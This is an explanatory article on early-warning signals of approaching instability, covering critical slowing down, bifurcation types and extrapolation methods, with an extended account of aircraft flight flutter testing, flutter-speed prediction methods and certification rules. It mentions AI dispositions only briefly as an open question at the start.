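# Early-warning signals of approaching instability: falling damping, critical slowing down, and whether AI dispositions could show them

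## Why would a system show that it is about to lose stability?

An early-warning signal of instability is a measurable change that appears in a system before it leaves its present state. Most such signals rely on the fact that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they near the point where they lose stability. Flight-test engineers track how fast a wing's vibration dies out to estimate the airspeed at which it would no longer die out. Ecologists and climate scientists look for the same slowing in records of fish stocks, lakes and ocean currents. A newer and far less settled question is whether comparable measurements could warn that an AI system's dispositions, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways across situations, are about to change.

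### Recovery rate and threshold

All of these uses share a few terms. The state of a system is the set of numbers that describes it at a given moment, such as the deflection of a wing or the amount of algae in a lake. A state is stable if the system returns to it after a small disturbance, like a gust or a warm week, and the recovery rate is how fast the disturbance dies away. The control parameter is a background condition that changes slowly, such as airspeed for the wing or nutrient load for the lake. The threshold is the value of the control parameter at which the present state stops being stable.

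A system approaching instability can behave like a ball in a bowl of thick oil as the bowl slowly flattens. While the bowl is steep, a nudged ball slides back quickly. As the bowl flattens, the ball takes longer to return after each nudge because the slope under it is gentler, although a photograph of the ball at rest would show almost nothing of the change. Once the bottom is flat, the ball does not return at all. Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) express this mathematically in *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*: the curvature of the bowl at its lowest point sets the recovery rate, and the curvature reaches zero at the threshold.

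Van Nes and Scheffer (2007), in *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates*, use continuity to explain why the recovery rate declines gradually near a threshold instead of dropping suddenly to zero. Small disturbances shrink on one side of the threshold and grow on the other. At the threshold they do neither, so the recovery rate there is zero. If continuous equations govern the system, the rate has to pass through all the small values on its way to zero, and this decline is called critical slowing down.

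The argument doesn't establish how far from the threshold recovery begins to slow, and a slowdown that began only very close to it would be of no practical use as a warning. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reports that in the models researchers have analysed, the slowing typically starts far from the threshold.

### What slow recovery does to natural fluctuations

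Real systems rarely sit still long enough for anyone to watch a single clean recovery. Weather, turbulence and chance events disturb them all the time. The simplest equation for this situation describes the distance x of the state from its resting value:

dx = −k x dt + s dW

The first term pulls x back toward zero at the recovery rate k. The second adds a random push at every instant, with strength s. Without the pushes, x would shrink as exp(−kt).

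In a short time dt, the noise adds s² dt to the variance of x, while the pull removes 2k dt times the variance already there. The two balance when the variance equals s²/(2k). A deviation of size x shrinks on average to x exp(−kd) after an interval d, so the correlation between readings d apart is exp(−kd). When d is the spacing between successive readings, this correlation is called the lag-1 autocorrelation.

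If k falls from 1 to 0.1 while the noise stays the same, the variance grows tenfold. The correlation between readings one time unit apart rises from 0.37 to 0.90, so each reading resembles the one before it much more closely. Rising variance and rising autocorrelation are the two standard early-warning signals in ecology and climate science, and both are indirect measures of k.

Variance and autocorrelation can each mislead. The variance depends on s as well as on k, so rougher surroundings can produce the same tenfold rise with no loss of stability. The autocorrelation does not depend on s, but it does depend on the sampling interval. With k at 0.1, readings ten time units apart again have a correlation of 0.37. For this reason Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, prefer to convert the autocorrelation back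 into a recovery rate, which is minus its logarithm divided by the interval. Sieber and Thompson (2011), in *Nonlinear softening as a predictive precursor to climate tipping*, tried estimates based on variance and on autocorrelation in simulated series and found that the estimates' local ups and downs were strongly correlated, so requiring both indicators to rise together may add less than it seems to.

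The formulas also assume that the bowl flattens. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes models in which the bowl's sides get steeper while the range of states from which the system can return gets narrower. In these models, the variance and the autocorrelation both fall as the transition approaches.

The idea is older than its use in ecology. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes trace it to the statistical physics of magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism. C. Wissel applied it to systems with a few variables in 1984, and van Nes and Scheffer credit him with the general proof that recovery slows to zero. A separate line of work started from noise. According to *A study of the premonitions of chaos* (Vaidya, Doughty and He, 1992), K. Wiesenfeld showed in 1985 that a little noise strongly alters the frequency spectrum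 of a system near such a threshold, so the altered spectrum can serve as a warning sign. The 2009 review by Scheffer and colleagues brought the scattered results together and argued that the same symptoms might appear in lakes, climates, markets and brains.

### Vibrations

After a gust, a wing swings back and forth past its resting position many times, and each swing is a little smaller than the last. The curve through the peaks of the swings, called the envelope, decays at rate k. A structure can vibrate in several patterns, or modes, each with its own frequency and decay. Engineers state a mode's decay as a damping ratio, which is the recovery rate relative to the frequency, expressed as a percentage of the damping that would just prevent oscillation.

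The envelope of a lightly damped mode with damping ratio ζ shrinks to exp(−2πζn) of its starting height after n cycles, so the amplitude halves in about 0.11/ζ cycles. That is about 3 cycles at a damping ratio of 3.3 per cent and about 28 at 0.4 per cent. A person could see the difference in the trace without any statistics.

The lag-1 autocorrelation is a much poorer guide here. For a vibration in steady noise, the correlation between readings an interval d apart is close to exp(−kd) cos(ωd), where ω is 2π times the number of cycles per unit time. With twenty readings per cycle, the correlation stays within about a hundredth of 0.95 as the damping ratio falls from 3.3 to 0.4 per cent, because the cosine dominates. With two readings per cycle, it is negative and falls from −0.90 to −0.99. The correlation behaves as it does in the non-oscillating case only when the readings are one full cycle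 apart. It then rises from 0.81 to 0.98, because readings at that spacing track the envelope.

According to *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals* (Bury, Bauch and Anand, 2020), slowing down shifts the fluctuations toward low frequencies in a system that recovers without oscillating. Before a transition that involves oscillation, the peak at the oscillation's frequency instead grows taller and narrower.

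Still, some studies find that lag-1 autocorrelation rises before oscillation sets in. *System Identification near a Hopf Bifurcation via the Noise-Induced Dynamics* (2021) cites earlier work in which autocorrelation and variance both increased well before the onset, and in the experiments of *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals* (2021) the autocorrelation grew until it levelled off at 1. This is compatible with the cosine formula. If most of the signal measured far from the threshold is unrelated background noise, the correlation starts low and climbs as the vibration grows out of that background. The rise would then be a real signal, but it would depend on the sampling and the background as much as on the damping.

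### Fold and Hopf bifurcations

Mathematicians call such a threshold a bifurcation. Two kinds matter most here, and the recovery rate approaches zero differently in each.

At a fold bifurcation, a stable state merges with an unstable one and both disappear. The standard example is x' = m − x², where x' is the rate of change of x and m is the control parameter. While m is positive, there are two resting values, a stable one at √m and an unstable one at −√m. The system returns to √m from any starting point above −√m, but from any point below it, x decreases without limit. As m falls, the two resting values approach each other and meet at m = 0. For negative m there is no resting value, and the system has to jump somewhere else. A small disturbance of the stable state dies away at rate 2√m, so the recovery rate falls as the square root of the remaining distance to the threshold.

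At a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state gives way to growing oscillation. One example is flutter, the self-feeding vibration of a wing or tail that begins when the airflow supplies more energy than the structure loses. Beyond the flutter speed, a wing at rest is still a solution of the equations, but its damping is negative, so the slightest disturbance grows. Because the steady state exists on both sides of the threshold, its damping normally passes through zero at a finite, nonzero slope, so the recovery rate just before the threshold is proportional to the distance from it.

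An observer cannot tell from either law how severe the change will be once stability is lost. Thompson (2010), in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, distinguishes safe bifurcations, where a new motion grows continuously from nothing and disappears if the control parameter is reversed, from dangerous ones, where the system jumps to a distant state and reversing the control parameter does not restore the old one. Folds are dangerous. Hopf bifurcations can be safe or dangerous, and the damping falls to zero in the same way in both cases. Van Nes and Scheffer add that recovery can also slow down in a system that becomes more sensitive to its conditions but never loses stability. Some jumps happen without a falling recovery rate because they are caused by a chance disturbance or by conditions changing too quickly.

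### Extrapolating to zero

If the recovery rate reaches zero at the threshold, measuring it at a few settings of the control parameter and extending a straight line through the measurements to zero gives a good estimate of the threshold near a Hopf bifurcation. Near a fold, the same method is unsafe because it puts the threshold farther away than it is.

In the earlier example, x' = m − x², with the control parameter m falling toward the threshold at 0, the recovery rate is 2 at m = 1 and 1.41 at m = 0.5. A straight line through these two readings reaches zero at m = −0.71, so someone relying on it at m = 0.5 would think there was more than twice as much room left as there is. Taking the readings closer to the threshold makes the error smaller, but the line still overestimates the room left, because the rate falls ever more steeply as m approaches 0. Extrapolating the square of the rate corrects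 this. The squares are 4 and 2, and a line through them reaches zero at exactly m = 0. Ashwin and colleagues use this rule for a control parameter that drifts steadily through a fold.

The result is exact only if the equation is purely quadratic. Clarke and colleagues use a slightly more complex one, in which the state changes at a rate proportional to x − x³/3 − μ and the fold lies at μ = 0.67. The table gives the outcome for readings at μ = 0 and at μ = 0.33, halfway to the threshold. It also shows the result of mistakenly applying the fold's rule to a Hopf bifurcation.

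| Threshold and readings | True threshold | Line through the rate | Line through its square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, x' = m − x², readings at m = 1 and 0.5 | 0 | −0.71 | 0 |
| Fold, model of Clarke and colleagues, readings at μ = 0 and 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.02 | 0.61 |
| Hopf, recovery rate equal to m, readings at m = 1 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |

Squaring is therefore a good correction for a fold, even at some distance from the threshold, but it is too pessimistic for a Hopf bifurcation, so an observer has to know or guess which kind of threshold lies ahead.

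The fold error appeared when Thompson extrapolated autocorrelation in a straight line to 1, using the output of a climate model that drifts through a fold and an ice-core temperature record from before the end of the last glaciation. In both cases the jump came earlier than the line predicted. He attributes this to the square-root bend and to random disturbances that knock the system out of its state before it reaches the fold. Squaring the recovery rate corrects for the bend but not for the disturbances.

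Other difficulties remain after the correction. Ashwin and colleagues simulated 1,000 runs in which the control parameter rose, at random, either past a fold or to a value well short of it, and tested how well the squared rate could identify the runs about to jump. It did well when the fold was close and the forecast short, but its skill fell quickly at longer range, even in this idealised case. They also built an example with a second component whose recovery rate stayed nearly constant at about 2.8. Until late in the run, this was the slowest recovery in the system, so the data reflected it and showed hardly any trend to extrapolate until shortly before the threshold.

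The variance gives another way to make the same estimate. It equals s²/(2k), so it grows without limit as k goes to zero, along a curve whose shape depends on the kind of threshold. In *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone*, Masuda (2026) tests at each setting of the control parameter whether the measured variance fits such a curve better than a straight line, and estimates the position of the threshold only if it does.

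### Two ways to measure recovery

An observer can disturb the system and time its return, or leave it alone and analyse its natural fluctuations. Often only the second, passive method is possible, since nobody can, for example, displace an ocean current to measure how it recovers.

Thompson sets out the usual passive procedure, which H. Held and T. Kleinen introduced for climate records. The analyst spaces the readings evenly, subtracts a slow moving average to remove the drift of the resting state, and slides a window along what remains. In each window, regressing each reading on the one before it gives the autocorrelation, and from that the recovery rate. The window must be long compared with the recovery time, so that it contains enough fluctuations to average over. It must also be short compared with the time over which the control parameter drifts, so that the estimate doesn't mix different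 conditions. Very near the threshold, no window can meet both requirements, because recovery has become slower than the drift.

This takes more data than one might expect. George, Kachhara and Ambika (2021), in *Early warning signals for critical transitions in complex systems*, give the standard error of an autocorrelation A estimated from N readings as the square root of (1 − A²)/(N − 3), and warn that the true error is larger. Suppose the recovery rate k is 0.1 and the readings are one time unit apart. With 100 readings, a range of two standard errors on either side of A corresponds to recovery rates from about 0.01 to 0.20, which includes both a system about to lose stability and one that recovers twice as fast as the real system. With 1,000 readings, the range narrows to between 0.07 and 0.13.

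The active method avoids much of this. An observer can directly time the decay after a kick of known size, however strong the background noise, provided the kick stands out from it. The disturbance halves in 0.7 time units at k = 1 and in 7 at k = 0.1. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the kicks can be very small, since the rate of return close to the resting state is what matters, and that disturbing one small part of a large system may be enough.

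Near a fold, though, the test becomes both more valuable and harder to do. In x' = m − x², the distance from the stable state to the edge and the recovery rate both equal 2√m. As m falls from 1 to 0.01, the largest safe kick toward the edge shrinks tenfold and recovery takes ten times as long, while the natural fluctuations that obscure the response become about three times as large.

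## How do engineers estimate the flutter speed without reaching it?

Flight-test engineers mainly use the active method, in which they disturb an aircraft at a series of safe airspeeds and extrapolate to the airspeed at which its damping would reach zero. They can't just fly faster until flutter begins. Yıldız (2007), in *Aeroelastic Stability Prediction Using Flutter Flight Test Data*, explains that beyond the critical speed, a very small increase makes the oscillation grow so fast that pilots usually have no time to slow down before the structure fails.

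### How two modes feed on the airflow

The most common kind of flutter involves a bending mode, in which the wingtip moves up and down, and a torsion mode, in which the wing twists along its length. On the ground, the two modes have separate frequencies and hardly affect each other. In flight, twisting changes the angle at which the wing meets the air, which changes the lift and bends the wing. The bending in turn alters the forces that twist it.

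At low speeds the air mostly adds damping, because a wing that moves upward meets the air at a smaller angle and loses lift. The coupling between the modes has a different effect, which a simplified pair of equations can show:

x″ + 0.1x′ + x + qy = 0

y″ + 0.1y′ + 4y − qx = 0

Here x is the bending, y is the twist, and each prime marks a rate of change. The control parameter q is the dynamic pressure, half the air density times the square of the airspeed, and it sets the size of the air forces. The units are arbitrary. At q = 0 the two modes have frequencies of 1 and 2, and both recover at a rate of 0.05.

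The two coupling terms have opposite signs, so the air can add energy to the vibration. With equal signs, the coupling would only pass energy back and forth between bending and twist. The energy added in one cycle is 2q times the area of the loop that x and y trace when plotted against each other. If the wing bends and twists in step, the loop collapses into a line, which encloses no area, so the air adds no energy. When the twist is out of step with the bending, the direction in which the loop is traced determines whether the vibration gains or loses energy.

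As q increases, the two frequencies move toward each other, but bending and twist stay in step and neither recovery rate changes. The frequencies meet at q = 1.5. Beyond that, one mode goes around its loop in the direction that takes energy from the air, and the other goes the opposite way. The first mode's recovery rate therefore falls, and the second's rises by the same amount because the damping terms alone fix their sum at 0.1. At q = 1.508 the falling rate reaches zero and flutter begins.

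Airspeed varies as the square root of q, so in this example all the damping is lost within the last 0.3 per cent of airspeed, or about 1.4 knots for an aircraft that flutters at 500 knots. Yıldız calls such a sudden loss explosive flutter and associates it with strongly coupled modes, whose damping may increase until shortly before flutter. The loss is often more gradual in real wings. Their modes have unequal damping and the air forces lag behind the motion, so bending and twist can fall out of step before the frequencies meet.

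### Von Schlippe's amplitude plot

In the early 1930s, the usual test was to fly an aircraft to its maximum speed and see whether it stayed stable. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) describes the first formal flight flutter test, which von Schlippe carried out in Germany in 1935. He used a rotating unbalanced weight to shake the aircraft at its resonant frequencies, repeated this at progressively higher airspeeds, and plotted the amplitude of the response against airspeed. He estimated the flutter speed as the airspeed at which the curve appeared to be heading to infinity.

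This plot shows the same loss of damping as a timed decay. When an oscillating force of fixed amplitude shakes a mode at its natural frequency, the vibration grows until the energy lost in each cycle equals the energy supplied. The vibration's amplitude is then 1/(2ζ) times the deflection that a constant force of the same size would cause, where ζ is the damping ratio. This factor is 15 at a damping ratio of 3.3 per cent and 125 at 0.4 per cent. The reciprocal of von Schlippe's amplitude is therefore proportional to the damping ratio, and both reach zero at the same airspeed.

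The method's weakness is that the shaker has to stay on the resonance, which gets narrower as the damping falls. At a damping ratio of 0.4 per cent, a frequency error of half a per cent reduces the multiplication from 125 to 78. An engineer would read this as a damping ratio of 0.64 per cent and overestimate how safe the aircraft was. Kehoe reports that the exciter on the Martin XPBM-1, an American flying boat, did not stay tuned to the resonance. The Germans used the method until a crash in 1938, which Kehoe attributes to inadequate excitation and recording equipment.

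From the 1950s, test teams often ran the shaker at a resonant frequency, stopped it abruptly and measured how the vibration decayed. They could calculate the damping ratio from this decay without knowing the force the shaker had applied.

### A test campaign, step by step

Engineers begin a flutter test campaign on the ground. Graf and Vollan (2026), in *Dornier Seastar CD2*, describe a campaign for a twin-engined amphibious aircraft whose flutter test flights ended in November 2025. The German Aerospace Center carried out the ground vibration test, which measures the frequency, damping and shape of each mode without airflow. The engineering company AeroFEM compared its computer model of the structure with these measurements and calculated which modes could flutter. It found two critical types of flutter, the classical coupling of wing bending and torsion and a similar coupling in the horizontal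 tail that occurred only when several higher-frequency modes of the tail and control surfaces were involved.

The calculation also shortens the flight test. Under the European rules for smaller aircraft, a team that has done this calculation needs to excite and detect only the critical modes in flight.

A computed prediction can be sensitive to small changes in the model, though. NASA flew a small test wing attached to an F-15, and Lind (2003), in *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer*, reports that minor changes of mass in the wing's original model caused extremely large changes in the predicted flutter speed. The model also could not match the measured frequencies and mode shapes at the same time. The team replaced it with one that took both directly from the ground test.

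Engineers take the first flight measurements well below the predicted flutter speed. The pilot holds speed and altitude constant while the team records vibrations, and each such recording is called a "test point". For NASA's test wing, each test point lasted 30 seconds in natural turbulence, then 60 seconds in which an exciter vibrated the wing at frequencies rising from 5 to 35 Hz. The exciter was six thin patches that stretched or shrank when a voltage was applied. The engineers placed them to excite both bending and torsion (Lind, Voracek and colleagues, 2002, *A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer*).

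Full-size aircraft offer several other ways to do this:

- A pilot can hit the stick or kick the pedals, which needs no extra equipment but excites modes only up to about 10 Hz.
- Small single-shot rockets give a sharp push lasting about 20 milliseconds.
- A small moving vane at the wingtip can sweep through a range of frequencies, although its force depends on the airspeed.
- Turbulence costs nothing and shakes the whole aircraft at once, but often too weakly.

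A test can miss flutter if the excitation is too weak. Kehoe describes a 1950s test in which rudder pulses produced no flutter at one speed, but small rockets later set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. An older American rule for small aeroplanes, reprinted by Chan Robles, therefore required "proper and adequate attempts to induce flutter".

Engineers then identify the frequency and damping of each mode from the recordings. They once did this by measuring successive peaks of a decaying trace by hand. Since the 1970s, computers have converted the recordings into a spectrum and fitted a curve to each resonance. The width of a resonance at half its peak power is twice the damping ratio times its frequency, so a 10 Hz mode with a damping ratio of 1 per cent has a peak 0.2 Hz wide. Resolving that peak takes a recording much longer than 5 seconds, and a damping ratio of 0.1 per cent requires a recording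 ten times as long.

Specialists may disagree about the result. Yıldız recounts that an engineer named Koenig sent vibration records from Airbus A310 flights to seven experts in four European countries. Their estimates varied by up to 5 per cent for frequency and up to 43 per cent for damping.

The Seastar team had planned to rely on stick raps and pedal kicks. A simulated flight test showed that the team's existing software would not separate all the critical modes, some of which lay close together. In the early low-speed flights, the tail, which sits behind the propellers, also shook so much in their wake that the response to the kicks barely stood out.

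Graf therefore added a method that treats this background shaking as the excitation. At each frequency, the software calculates how all the sensor signals vary together and separates this variation into independent patterns. A peak in the strength of the leading pattern marks a mode, and the pattern shows the mode's shape. Graf and Vollan report that the noise-based and kick-based methods together captured all the critical modes and agreed very well with the flutter calculation.

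Test teams had tried to use turbulence alone to excite the aircraft since the late 1950s, with mixed results. In one comparison that Kehoe describes, a vane excited all the structural modes of an F-16XL, while light-to-moderate turbulence excited only the 8 Hz mode well. Turbulence also gave consistently lower damping estimates than the vane. Underestimating damping is safer than overestimating it, but the error distorts any trend in damping when the strength of the turbulence changes between test points.

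Finally, the engineers add the new damping values to those from lower speeds, extend the trend to the next planned speed, and decide whether the aircraft may fly at that speed. In tests of a KC-135 with winglets, the damping of two modes near 2.6 and 3.0 Hz fell as the airspeed rose, until the team judged it unsafe to continue. Kehoe considers the warning adequate in that case mainly because the damping fell gradually. Engineers may have to repeat the sequence many times, and the basic F-14 alone required 489 shaker sweeps.

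Kehoe regards the acceleration from one test point to the next as the most hazardous part of the test. During it, engineers have no current damping estimate and must rely on raw vibration traces and their experience. He recommends estimating damping continuously in real time, which would fill this gap and make separate test points unnecessary.

### Five ways to predict the flutter speed

*Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) compares five methods. Four fit a curve to a quantity measured at successive test points. The fifth, the flutterometer, searches a computer model for the lowest speed at which the aircraft might become unstable.

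| Method | Quantity | Predicted flutter point | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damping extrapolation | Damping ratio ζ of each mode | ζ = 0 | The trend continues smoothly |
| Envelope function | Shape parameter S of the decay after a kick | S = 2/T, where T is the length of the recording | One mode dominates the decay near flutter |
| Zimmerman–Weissenburger flutter margin | F, from the frequencies and recovery rates of two modes | F = 0 | Only these two modes interact |
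| Discrete-time autoregressive margin | G, from a regression on earlier readings | G = 0 | Turbulence acts as white noise on two modes |
| Flutterometer | Stability of a range of models consistent with the flight data | Lowest speed at which a model in the range is unstable | The range includes the real aircraft |

**Damping extrapolation** is the most common method. Lind fits the damping ratios ζ at airspeeds V with the curve ζ = a + bV + cV², and estimates the flutter speed as the largest V at which the curve reaches zero.

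Extrapolating from damping measurements can give a badly wrong flutter speed, as the simplified wing above shows. Suppose a team takes measurements at q = 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which are 58, 71 and 81 per cent of the flutter speed. The recovery rate is 0.05 at all three points. The damping ratio of the bending mode falls slightly, from 4.8 to 4.3 per cent, but only because the mode's frequency rises. A second-order curve fitted to the three damping ratios gives a flutter speed that is 50 per cent too high.

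**The envelope function** avoids identifying separate modes. The analyst combines the response y(t) to a sharp kick with a copy H(t), in which every frequency component is shifted by a quarter of a cycle:

env(t) = √(y(t)² + H(t)²)

This gives the envelope of the decay, env(t). Its mean time is the integral of t·env(t) over the recording divided by the integral of env(t), and the shape parameter S is the inverse of the mean time. The division cancels the size of the kick. For a single mode that dies away well within the recording, S is the recovery rate k. Without damping, the envelope stays level, so for a recording of length T the mean time is T/2 and S is 2/T.

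Lind fits S with a second-order curve in airspeed. Yıldız points out that S doesn't fall all the way to 2/T in a real structure because other modes are still damped, but recommends the method as a quick check on whether the overall damping has changed since the last test point.

**The flutter margin** that N. H. Zimmerman and J. T. Weissenburger published in 1964 combines damping with frequency. If the two modes have recovery rates k₁ and k₂ and frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ in radians per unit time, the formula that Lind gives can be rearranged as:

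F = [k₁k₂/(k₁ + k₂)²] × [(ω₂ − ω₁)² + (k₁ + k₂)²] × [(ω₂ + ω₁)² + (k₁ + k₂)²]

The product k₁k₂ makes F zero as soon as either mode has no damping left. While both modes are stable, F is positive.

F is easier to extrapolate than damping because of where it comes from. The motion of two coupled modes leads to a fourth-order equation, s⁴ + A₃s³ + A₂s² + A₁s + A₀ = 0, whose solutions contain the recovery rates and frequencies. A standard test from control theory, the Routh criterion, determines stability from the coefficients without solving the equation:

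F = A₂(A₁/A₃) − (A₁/A₃)² − A₀

The air forces change the structure's stiffness in proportion to q. Under the method's simplifying assumptions, F contains only products of two such stiffness terms, so it is quadratic in q. The recovery rates are solutions of the full equation and can change sharply with q where the frequencies meet.

In the simplified wing, F = 2.275 − q². At the same three test points, F is 2.03, 1.71 and 1.28, and a second-order curve through these values reaches zero at q = 1.508. This result is exact only because the example satisfies all the method's assumptions. The method detects approaching flutter from the narrowing gap between the frequencies, even though neither recovery rate has changed.

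The margin is also less sensitive to errors in damping. When both modes are lightly damped and recover at the same rate, overestimating one rate by 43 per cent changes F by about 3 per cent. This advantage shrinks near flutter. If one mode recovers at a tenth of the other's rate, the same error in the slower rate raises F by 32 per cent. The method also assumes two modes, a limitation that later researchers addressed by extending it to flutter involving one or three. Yıldız cites work that applied it to more complex structures with acceptable accuracy.

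**The discrete-time autoregressive margin**, which H. Torii and Y. Matsuzaki developed, needs only turbulence. A single earlier reading, which is all that lag-1 autocorrelation uses, cannot separate damping from frequency, so this method expresses each reading as a weighted sum of the previous four, plus present and recent random pushes. The weights determine two complex numbers, z₁ and z₂, one for each mode. The magnitude of each is exp(−kd), where d is the time between readings, so it reaches 1 when the damping is gone. If z₂* is the complex conjugate of z₂, the margin is, up to a constant factor:

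G = (1 − |z₁|²)(1 − |z₂|²) |1 − z₁z₂|² |1 − z₁z₂*|² / (1 − |z₁|²|z₂|²)²

Either of the first two factors makes G zero at flutter. For closely spaced readings, G is approximately d⁴ times F, so the method is another way to estimate the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin. Lind fits it with the same kind of curve. Because the method uses no exciter, the turbulence has to shake both modes strongly enough for engineers to observe them.

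**The flutterometer** starts from a theoretical model of the aircraft. At each test point, the software compares the model's predicted response with the measured one. It then allows for errors in the model's stiffness, damping, air forces and sensor signals, making them just large enough for the resulting range of models to include the measurement. Finally, it uses μ-analysis, a technique that examines the whole range at once, to find the highest airspeed up to which every model remains stable.

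The result is a worst-case speed instead of a best estimate. Calculating it doesn't require three good test points or a visible fall in damping, so it can be useful from the first flight. The guarantee holds only if the errors found at the speeds already flown also cover those at higher speeds. During the flights of NASA's test wing, engineers in the control room still used damping as their main guide and deliberately went beyond the flutterometer's limit to find out how conservative that limit was.

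Kim (2026) reports in *Prediction of Critical Aeroelastic Damping Using Dynamic Eigen Decomposition of Sensor Measurements* that damping extrapolation is still normal practice in certification. Kim proposes adding artificial damping to a mathematical model built from sensor data. The amount of negative damping needed to bring the aircraft exactly to the edge of instability equals its real damping, and the calculation can be repeated for dynamic pressures that nobody has flown. Kim demonstrated the method in a computer simulation of a wing with four flaps, not in a flight test.

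### What certification requires

Early American rules set no numerical margin. The 1931 rule required that "no surface shall show any signs of flutter or appreciable vibration", according to *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for manufacturers of large aircraft. In the mid-1940s, the rules introduced a safety factor of 1.2 on airspeed. A historical text reproduced by the FAA (2022) allowed a smaller factor if the aircraft was unlikely to reach that speed and had "a proper margin of damping" at its design dive speed, the highest speed for which engineers design the structure.

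Section 25.629 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) now requires large aircraft to be free from flutter throughout their design range of speeds and altitudes, enlarged by a margin of 15 per cent in equivalent airspeed. Equivalent airspeed is the speed that would produce the same dynamic pressure at sea level, so the margin is 32 per cent in dynamic pressure. For aircraft designed to stay below the speed of sound, the enlarged range may stop at that speed.

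The rule also contains a damping criterion, but without a number. It requires "a proper margin of stability" at all speeds up to the design dive speed, and no large and rapid reduction in stability as the aircraft approaches that speed. A copy of the rule that CustomsMobile checked in February 2026 has the same 15 per cent margin and also requires full-scale flight flutter tests up to the highest dive speed demonstrated in flight. The European regulator, EASA (2026), presents the rule and its European counterpart, CS 25.629, together as the main requirement for aeroelastic stability.

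Manufacturers normally show by calculation that the 15 per cent margin is free of flutter, and pilots do not have to fly through it. Flight tests check the calculation at speeds that pilots can reach safely. If the measured frequencies and damping follow the computed curves up to the dive speed, engineers have some reason to trust the curves a little further. They can stop and correct the model before going faster if the measurements diverge from the curves.

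Small speed steps support this comparison by limiting how much damping the aircraft can lose before the next measurement. They work well if the damping falls gradually, but no practical step would be small enough to catch the drop in the simplified wing. With a 15 per cent margin, that wing's dive speed would be at q = 1.14, where both modes still recover as quickly as they do on the ground. Engineers who measured only damping in a flight test would find nothing wrong. But the flutter margin F would already have fallen by 57 per cent, and a sound calculation would show that damping drops suddenly just beyond the 15 per cent margin.

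Calculation is also the only practical way to cover many of the failures in the rules, such as a broken engine support, the loss of two hydraulic systems or ice on the wings. Under the FAA guidance, the aircraft must remain stable in these conditions up to the dive speed or a limit based on 115 per cent of the design cruising speed, whichever is higher. Manufacturers must also consider other combinations of failures unless they can show that the combination is extremely improbable. For the systems that move the control surfaces, this means less than one occurrence in a billion flight hours.

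## How good were the predictions when flutter was actually reached?

A successful flutter test usually doesn't check the predicted flutter speed, because the pilot stops accelerating before flutter begins. Lind notes that teams had used the various prediction methods in flight but had rarely come near the flutter speed. Two research projects, one with NASA's small wing on the F-15 and the other with a jet-powered drone called P-FLEX, flew a structure until flutter damaged it. In both, damping measured close to the flutter speed predicted that speed to within a few per cent. The F-15 flights also showed that damping measured at lower speeds can give little indication of flutter.

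### The Aerostructures Test Wing

NASA's wing, the Aerostructures Test Wing, had a span of 1.5 feet and weighed 2.66 pounds. Engineers built it mainly from fibreglass, foam and carbon fibre, and designed it to flutter at a speed the F-15 could reach. The F-15 carried it through 21 test points on four flights. Flutter destroyed the wing on the last flight, at 10,000 feet and an equivalent airspeed of about 460 knots.

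Only 15 of the test points gave a usable damping estimate. At the others, the bending mode, the one losing damping, didn't vibrate strongly enough for engineers to identify it.

Lind first analysed each Mach number separately, because the prediction methods assume a constant Mach number. The F-15 had flown each Mach number at three altitudes, since the denser air at lower altitudes raises the dynamic pressure. The table compares the predictions at two Mach numbers with Lind's reference speeds, in feet per second.

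| Method | Mach 0.55 | Error | Mach 0.80 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping extrapolation | 664 | +0.6% | 882 | +1.3% |
| Envelope function | 732 | +10.9% | 884 | +1.5% |
| Zimmerman–Weissenburger flutter margin | no valid speed | – | 870 | −0.1% |
| Discrete-time autoregressive margin | 591 | −10.5% | 886 | +1.7% |
| Flutterometer | 652 | −1.2% | 852 | −2.2% |
| Reference speed | 660 | – | 871 | – |

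Flutter occurred only near Mach 0.8. Lind derived the other reference speeds from the characteristics of a model and assumptions about the wing's behaviour. This matters most for the flutterometer, because it also relies on a model of the wing. Its predictions were 1.1 to 2.2 per cent below the reference speed at all six Mach numbers compared. At the lower Mach numbers, this close agreement may partly reflect similarities between the two calculations.

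At Mach 0.80, all four curve-fitting methods came within 2 per cent of the reference speed. Three overestimated it by 11 to 15 feet per second, so an aircraft flown to the predicted speed would already have been fluttering.

The same methods were unreliable at lower Mach numbers. The flutter margin gave no valid flutter speed at four of the six, because the fitted curve reached zero only at a negative or imaginary speed. At Mach 0.65, the autoregressive margin predicted flutter at 2,867 feet per second, almost four times the reference speed.

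Damping extrapolation predicted flutter to within 1.5 per cent at Mach 0.70 and 0.80, where all three test points had usable damping. The method fits a second-order curve, which needs three points. At Mach 0.75, only two points had usable damping, and the method gave no valid speed. Mach 0.55 also had only two, so the apparently accurate prediction there was probably luck.

Lind then pooled the data across Mach numbers and predicted the flutter speed at 10,000 feet, updating the prediction after each test point. Below about 350 knots, the curve-fitting methods gave scattered predictions and sometimes no valid speed. With faster test points included, they converged on 460 knots, and damping extrapolation and the flutter margin did particularly well.

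The measured damping explains this change. It showed no trend toward instability until about 350 knots, which is 76 per cent of the flutter speed and 58 per cent of the dynamic pressure at flutter. If a large aircraft had the same flutter speed and just met the 15 per cent certification margin, its design dive speed would be 400 knots. Its engineers could see the damping fall only between 350 and 400 knots.

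The frequencies gave even less warning. On the ground, the bending and torsion modes had frequencies of 14 and 22 Hz, and Lind found no sign of them converging until very close to flutter. In the simplified wing of the previous section, the frequencies converge first and the damping falls only at the end. An engineer therefore can't assume that either one will always change first.

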